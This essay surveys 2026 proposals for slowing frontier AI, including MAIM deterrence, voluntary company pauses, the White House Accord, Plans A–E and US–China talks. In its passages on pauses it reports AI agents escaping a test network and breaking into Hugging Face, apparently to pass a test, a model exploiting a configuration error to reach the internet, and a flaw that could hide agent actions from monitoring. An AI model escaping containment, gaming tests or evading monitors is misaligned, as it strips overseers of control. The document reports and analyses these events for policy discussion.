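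The arrangement is stable only while each side can see and reach the other's projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) want governments to discuss which activities would provoke a response, and to avoid protecting data centres so heavily that a rival takes it as preparation for a breakout. Inspections could gradually replace spying. Delaney adds that a government favouring MAIM could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

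Deterrence is one part of a three-part strategy. The second, nonproliferation, means keeping dangerous AI, and the chips needed to build it, away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces so that it can compete with its rivals without trying to build superintelligence. These aims can conflict, because good security keeps terrorists out but also makes a project harder for a rival government to watch and disrupt.

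### Seeing the line and responding in time

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, writing for himself rather than the institute, sets out the conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to build the dangerous system without crossing a red line that both sides understand and can monitor. The threat must be believable, the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival must take such harm into account when deciding what to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists much the same requirements.

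The red line that MAIM's supporters mention most is fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Abecassis objects that companies could reach it gradually, with each new model doing slightly more of the research, so a rival government could never point to a day when the line was crossed. Leading companies already say that their models speed up their own research, so this problem is no longer hypothetical.

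An intelligence recursion might also run too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. Delaney thinks MAIM works best at such intermediate speeds. If progress is much faster, China may notice too late, and if it is much slower, the United States may never gain a decisive lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that the country might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. The comparison supports MAIM only partly, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a rival might not notice that AI was doing 60% of a company's research instead of 50%.

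Each government would therefore need to see clearly what the other's companies are doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see. The state might instead have to threaten ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and other governments would treat that as blackmail.

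Hendrycks and Khoja think spies could do much of the work at first, since security at most AI companies is lax. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND warned that a state might attack too early on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor information would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that states would have the same fears and the same reasons to attack without MAIM. Discussing the rules beforehand should make a mistake less likely. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that governments would have good enough information to control it.

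They would also have to believe the danger was real. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so the Chinese government might overlook an American breakthrough even if it had excellent spies. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to be as alert as American ones, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

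### Sabotage that only delays

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its training to another site, divide the work among many places or put its computers underground. Abecassis reports that in the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both countries but never stopped AI development, though he admits that the sample is small.

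The threat of a delay may not deter a government that hopes to dominate the world. For a stronger deterrent, its rival would have to threaten targets outside the AI project, and Abecassis thinks this would make war more likely. Rehman and colleagues add that if giving up the project would be about as bad for a country as losing it to sabotage, the country might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

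Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A government that expected sabotage would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. It might also choose a less alarming way to develop AI. If it went on regardless, other countries would at least have clear evidence of what it intended. Delaney notes that frontier computing is concentrated in fairly few places, and that moving or protecting it would take long enough for a rival to catch up.

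How well MAIM works depends on how long computing stays concentrated. If companies learn to train leading models across many small sites, sabotage will become less effective, even if everyone agrees on the red lines.

Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the large concentrations of chips that frontier AI needs. Inspectors can find those more easily than they can judge what a model can do. This would mean giving up some useful AI, and the aim would become much closer to MIRI's halt.

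### The risk of war

The country making the threat also has much to fear. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they could ignore the threat.

Norms also favour the country that is building AI. Most governments see training a model as normal business and an armed attack on a data centre as an act of war. The RAND researchers called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think those words apply better to a country that tries to gain power over everyone else, and they regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand superintelligence. Opinion would have to change before a crisis, because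 a government under attack is unlikely to accept its attacker's new idea of self-defence.

A government could also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. It would also leave open the chance of an American victory.

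### Pressure on the country behind, and on the country ahead

Since the United States is ahead, the two strategies put pressure on different countries. Export controls hold back Chinese companies regardless of how those companies behave. MAIM would mainly restrain the United States, and only if an American project came close to decisive superiority. If China took the lead, the United States could threaten sabotage in the same way.

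The two strategies also need different people to act. To keep a lead, Congress and federal agencies have to enforce the controls for years, allied governments have to cooperate, and companies have to protect their models from theft and copying. A government with capable intelligence services and armed forces can threaten sabotage by itself. That makes MAIM easier to begin, but no other country can be sure of stopping a reckless government from using it. AI companies have little say in MAIM until their own government orders them to slow down.

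Both groups expect talks to follow. Anthropic wants the United States to negotiate with a lead large enough to get favourable terms. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until countries can replace it with inspections. Wildeford and Delaney point out that such a settlement would preserve today's balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without a slowdown, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by the United States.

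It would be hard to pursue both strategies fully. A country that wants to keep its lead has to protect its data centres and research, while MAIM requires them to stay exposed to sabotage. A lead of 12 to 24 months would also threaten Beijing most if AI had begun to do AI research, which is when Anthropic most wants the United States to have it. Delaney recommends research on verification whichever strategy a government prefers. If the United States agreed to slow down, it would have to prove to China that it had done so.

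## Companies that slow down first

A company can slow down without a treaty, a law or a rival's consent. It can postpone a training run and reassign its engineers the next day. Some people in the industry therefore want developers to act before governments do. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that companies should set voluntary standards while legislators work, because laws take time and AI advances very quickly, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

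Amodei also thinks good practices spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practices. That is plausible for practices that hurt a company less than losing good researchers would. A long pause is far more damaging, because a company that takes one may fall behind the frontier.

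### Pausing alone, on conditions or together

If only one developer pauses, how long that delays a dangerous system depends on who would build one next. Suppose developer A is on track to build a dangerous system in month 12, B is three months behind A, and C, in another country, is seven months behind A. All three work at the same speed and learn nothing from one another. The table shows the month in which each would build such a system.

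| Who pauses, and for how long | A | B | C | Time gained before anyone gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 15 | 19 | none |
| A, for six weeks | 13.5 | 15 | 19 | six weeks |
| A, for six months | 18 | 15 | 19 | three months |
| A and B, for six months | 18 | 21 | 19 | six months |
| A and B, for a year | 24 | 27 | 19 | seven months |

When the leading developer pauses, it delays the first dangerous system by the length of the pause or by its lead over the next developer that hasn't paused, whichever is shorter. If A is three months ahead of B and stops for six, A's safety researchers get all six months, but B builds the dangerous system after three. Real developers also copy one another, so A's pause slows B too if B relies on A's methods or outputs. But B speeds up if A's best researchers get bored and join it.

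Under a conditional pause, a company promises to stop if its rivals stop, or for as long as it is far enough ahead. This protects the leader from being overtaken. But if two companies set the same condition, each may wait for the other to stop first, and neither can easily see what the other is doing. OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

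Under coordinated pausing, several developers agree on what would make all of them pause. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in five steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development. Other developers, once notified, pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put safeguards in place. Developers resume the paused work only once the safeguards meet a set standard.

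Suppose B finds that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. B would stop developing that ability and warn A and C, which would stop similar work. The companies don't have to agree beforehand on when AI will become dangerous, because a test result starts the pause. However, a company that expects its model to fail has a reason to test less thoroughly, and a company whose model does fail has to tell its competitors.

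Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and enforced by public pressure. Developers could instead sign an agreement or have one auditor test everyone's models. In the strongest version, the law would require both the tests and the pauses.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised something close to a unilateral pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that models need as they become more capable, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

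This turned a unilateral promise into a conditional one and made a pause much less likely. The leading American developers are only weeks apart, so if they all followed the same rule, none of them would ever stop.

### Pauses that followed accidents

Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later that year:

| Company | When | What came before | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
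| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Some training of its latest models |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | Break-ins by its models during tests | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | A research model's escape onto the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
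| Anthropic | November to January or later | No incident | The main training run for its next model |

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a closed network when copies of them got onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently looking for data that would help them pass the test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for models it was preparing to release. Smaller training runs continued so that researchers could test new safeguards, according to *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* in the Russian magazine Profile. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

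The September pause was wider but shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, and engineers fixed them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead.

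OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, found other weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

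These pauses show that a large company can stop valuable work within days and use the time well, but not that it would stop because of a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident. Both companies also paused to repair their own security, which is a much smaller job than solving alignment.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Some employees also pressed for a slower pace, signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives".

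On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) linked to the letter and proposed a three-step plan. He said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months, such a group could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

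His steps run from the easiest to the hardest, though he says companies and governments need not follow the order strictly:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
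3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic took the first step alone. Companies need some way to check one another before they can rely on promises to slow down, and evaluators could provide one, though they don't slow anything down themselves. Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

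OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also take on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave the same gap as the European rules, since companies could still use unreleased models for AI research.

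Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

### What the evaluators can see

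On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly question the removals, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

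Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks neither company has delivered all the access it promised. He attributes this to the difficulty and expense of protecting trade secrets.

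Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor reports to an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings. METR might still make a conditional promise more believable. If it had evaluators in both companies, OpenAI could learn from someone other than Anthropic whether a training run had stopped.

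### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also calls for an independent outsider to assess the controls and a board committee to oversee them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the first of these measures includes making sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

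The Accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had misled investors about its safety controls, but it could keep training. It would also be hard to tell whether a company had broken the Accord, because it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules for them.

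None of the Accord's measures requires a company to slow down. Its main achievement is spreading the idea of outside assessment to companies that had been less keen on it. Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord as "a significant positive step". The Accord's text also says it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

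### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. He also said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

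He has a point, since no model stays in the lead for long. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

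Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

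The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85.

Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, closer to the extra "year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

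Within hours of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed shared standards of its own. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The proposal resembles Plan A's capability ceiling but includes no inspectors and no penalty for companies that ignore the limits.

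OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Companies would have to agree on a common test before using it to decide who should stop.

### Competition law and investors

Competition law makes it harder for companies to pause together than alone. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like a violation even if its purpose was safety. Alaga and Schuett see this as one of the main obstacles to their scheme. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

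Companies can reduce the legal risk by announcing pauses separately or by sharing only safety information, but the pause is then less reliable because no company is bound by it. Under the Accord, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, but a voluntary statement can't exempt them from competition law. Congress or a regulator would have to do that, so even the plan that starts with companies needs government action fairly early.

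Investors are another source of pressure. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, and announced its training delay 11 days later. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, but its shareholders can still sell if they think it is falling behind. The delay was six weeks, which is too short to show how shareholders would react to a year without a new model.

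Some critics think the calls for restraint serve the companies' commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slower AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Others accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that only large companies could afford to follow. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. A leading company's motives also matter less if outsiders can check what it does.

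### Developers that never join

A voluntary slowdown can't bind a company that prefers to keep going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases broke no promise, since the Accord doesn't limit training or releases. But if Google is B in the worked example, Anthropic can't gain the world more time by slowing down than its lead over Google.

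Even if every American company joins, Chinese developers also limit how long a slowdown can last. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. A joint American pause could therefore gain several months, which is far more than any pause in 2026 but less than the year or two he wants. He would lengthen the lead with chip controls and measures against copying, which raises the same difficulties as a strategy based on staying ahead. A slowdown could last much longer only if the US–China talks on AI produced limits.

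Supporters of company action reply that companies can develop the tools that binding rules will need. A law requiring outside evaluators would be easier to write after METR had worked inside Anthropic for a year, because legislators would know which records the evaluators needed and which trade secrets caused disputes. OpenAI has also estimated that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the compute those models use.

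The companies' requests for regulation have become more demanding. In June, Anthropic called for laws requiring frontier developers to publish risk reports and hire independent evaluators, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In November, Amodei also asked for a speed limit on self-improvement and restrictions on the most capable models. Under his preferred law, a regulator would set capability levels above which developers could not train or deploy models without suitable safeguards. He says only a law can make every company comply.

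Voluntary measures can also make binding rules less likely. Legislators who see evaluators and board committees already in place may decide that no law is needed, and Trump has presented the Accord as a way for companies to police themselves. Companies that want binding rules would have to keep lobbying for them after their voluntary measures had made the problem look less urgent.

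## How much political will each plan needs

The plans differ in how much political will they need, meaning how much the people in power must be willing to give up for safety. Anthropic's managers decided on their own to delay a training run, while MIRI's halt would need the consent of two rival governments. The other plans fall between these two.

### Five levels of willingness

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, ranks five strategies by the political will they need and estimates how much time most of them would allow for safety work. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which uses the same letters for slightly different plans.

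| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none |

Greenblatt's estimate of the risk that AI takes over rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Developers with ten years could make AI more capable slowly and invest heavily in safety. If the leading company had only a few months, it would have to hand over to AI systems quickly, perhaps in a makeshift way. Under Plan D, a small team with limited compute would prepare for a handover that had a plausible chance of being safe. Under Plan E there is hardly any such effort, so building political will is the most useful thing left to do.

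Plan C now looks harder than the table suggests. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so one that spent even two months on safety might fall behind its domestic rivals unless they slowed down too.

### Choosing what to work on

The safest plan may never be adopted, so someone deciding what to work on now also has to consider each plan's chance of adoption. A first step is to multiply that chance by the good the plan would do if adopted. In an example with invented numbers, an international deal has a 10% chance of adoption and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points, while a set of company safeguards has a 60% chance and would cut the risk by 10 points. The expected reduction is 4 points for the deal (0.10 × 40) and 6 points for the safeguards (0.60 × 10), so the safeguards rank higher even though they would do much less good if adopted.

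But someone choosing between the plans needs to compare how much their own work would add to each, not how much each plan is worth overall. Suppose a year of campaigning would raise the deal's chance from 10% to 11%, a gain of 0.4 points. A year inside a company might improve the safeguards so that they cut the risk by 10.5 points instead of 10. That gains only 0.3 points, because there is a 60% chance that the company uses them. Campaigning is now the better choice, although the deal is still unlikely.

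Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. This is good advice for an engineer who could get a job at one of those companies, but a former diplomat could probably do more for Plans A and B.

### The odds of a deal

*AI 2040* has its own odds. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports how likely five of its six authors think each plan is. One of them, Eli Lifland, also estimated how often each would prevent an AI takeover if the United States attempted it from early 2029:

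| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation, no sabotage | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 25–50% |

All five authors think a race is the most likely outcome. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise figures, and the figures vary a lot between sources. In 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 7% risk under an international agreement. A year later, *AI 2040* gave 19–30% for its own version of one.

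By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from a race to a verified slowdown would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points. He puts the chance of a race at 25%, so safety teams could achieve the same gain by raising the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race from 25% to about 27%. These figures are too rough to show which would be easier.

A signed deal might not last, either. Friedman notes that the proposal's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the odds of adoption, that leaves a 2–8% chance that a deal is signed and still working a decade later.

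When Hamamoto checked the document again on 4 October, the team's odds for Plan A were 3–15%, but its advice on where to start had changed. In the scenario, the international deal comes before serious American regulation. In August the team wrote that it might be better to regulate in the US first and then work towards an international deal. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones a little, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to adopt.

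This version needs only the US government's consent at first. One of the team's proposals would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would make companies reserve perhaps 70% of their compute for outside customers. On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use about half their compute for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would significantly slow the race.

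### Whether both governments could accept the same terms

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that the United States and China could fear the same disaster and still fail to find terms that suit them both. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back. Inspectors could check whether each side was keeping to the deal, but this wouldn't make the terms more attractive to either government.

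The scenario's terms could be hard for both the United States and China to accept. Hamamoto reports that the United States gets 35% of the world's AI compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Compared with ownership at the end of 2025, the American share of compute would fall by about half and China's would roughly quadruple. Many in Congress would call that a giveaway, even though the United States would still have nearly twice as much as China. One critic discussed by Mowshowitz thinks China might accept equality with America but would reject a deal that made American superiority permanent.

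Mowshowitz says that if this critic is right, there are probably no terms that both countries would prefer to no deal. He adds that many agreements looked impossible for the same reason until there was enough pressure to reach them.

Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out the plan, which he thinks requires each country to have the other's strengths as well as its own. An American president can't reorganise a privately owned industry alone. Congress controls spending, the courts protect property, and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. China's government can direct companies more easily, but it is much less suited to independent audits or to truthful reporting about sites with military links.

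Better information about AI might not change Chinese leaders' minds. Friedman argues that they could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI under international inspection.

The lack of rules for settling disputes may deter both governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI systems to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after they bargain and shout at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

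The essay's objection is that the two leaders could have had this argument without a treaty. A treaty is supposed to narrow what its members can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was meant to do. Plan A would also let each country destroy much of the other's economy along with its compute, so both would want to know beforehand what lesser steps they could take. Agreeing on such rules may be hard, because a rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

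Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks that open research and the threat to compute would leave the world better off than it is now, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. The critic answered that the missing rules would make governments less likely to sign. The critic has the better argument about adoption, because a leader has to judge the deal's risks before enjoying any of its benefits.

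The critic's other objection is that China may not expect to fall behind. According to the essay, the American lead in AI models is about eight months, and China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and many other technologies. The American lead could shrink, or be too short to give the United States lasting dominance. Even if it were long enough, China's leaders might not see the danger in time. A rising and confident China would then have little reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

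Kokotajlo conceded that this would seriously weaken China's reason to sign, but said it would make the United States want a deal more. He wrote that the country falling behind generally has more to gain from a deal. This makes the timing difficult, because the two countries can't both be behind. For both to want a deal, they would probably have to be nearly even, or both fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

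### What the two governments did in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of accidents, but President Donald Trump continued to reject limits on the technology. He and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

At the September meeting they created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't limit the talks to AI that surpasses humans.

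On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI would not be allowed to take major military actions on its own. China's state news agency said that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

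*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, also reports an agreement on AI safety. This report is weak evidence that either country accepted a limit on what its companies can build.

These steps resemble the start of the staged path that Scher and colleagues sketched. They also fit Friedman's list of modest measures, which includes crisis hotlines and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of the steps stops a company in either country from training a more capable model.

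On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

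Trump was also openly hostile to international rules. He told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but his government opposed "globalist regulation" and would not let anyone "control or stifle" the technology. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for cooperation. But Xi has proposed open-source AI and help for developing countries, which would spread the technology without slowing it down.

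American policy in 2026 therefore came closest to keeping a lead, with no public commitment to use that lead for safety. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that both governments may prefer to build trust first on something easier than AI and chips, such as farm trade.

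### Planning for today's politics or for a crisis

Some people propose only what governments might accept now. Friedman, for example, would start with narrow duties, a few inspections and concessions that either country could reverse. He wants national laws strong enough to survive a change of leader, and sees Plan A as a distant possibility at the end of that process. Each step would be useful even if the next one never came, but this approach doesn't ensure that the steps keep up with AI development.

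Others think what is politically possible can change faster than anyone can write a plan. Mowshowitz compares Plan A to the response to Covid. In January 2020, few people would have predicted that governments would soon keep their citizens at home and hand out trillions in cash. He thinks better planning in those early weeks would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have called the proposals crazy or authoritarian.

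The comparison is limited because a government could impose a lockdown without its rivals' agreement, and its citizens could see people dying. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a closer comparison, though it was much smaller. It prompted a pause at OpenAI and helped change Amodei's mind, but Trump continued to oppose binding limits. A worse incident might persuade him to accept them, but it could also push the two countries further apart if each blamed the other.

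Kokotajlo defends publishing an ambitious plan even if its audience probably won't follow it, because people who know what an adequate response would look like can see how far a politician's offer falls short. Hamamoto notes that Scott Alexander likewise describes Plan A as a minimum standard for judging such offers.

Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it is a mistake to ask for time before anyone knows how to use it. He doubts that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers how to make Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026, safe. He thinks that safety research has advanced along with AI, and that governments shouldn't give new institutions great power without a clear picture of the risks and solutions. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, goes further and rejects the idea of a master plan. Mowshowitz answers that even people who expect to muddle through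 should work out their options.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests a compromise for people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. They would agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred by a certain date. Both sides could accept this, because sceptics expect the triggers never to happen and worried people expect that they will.

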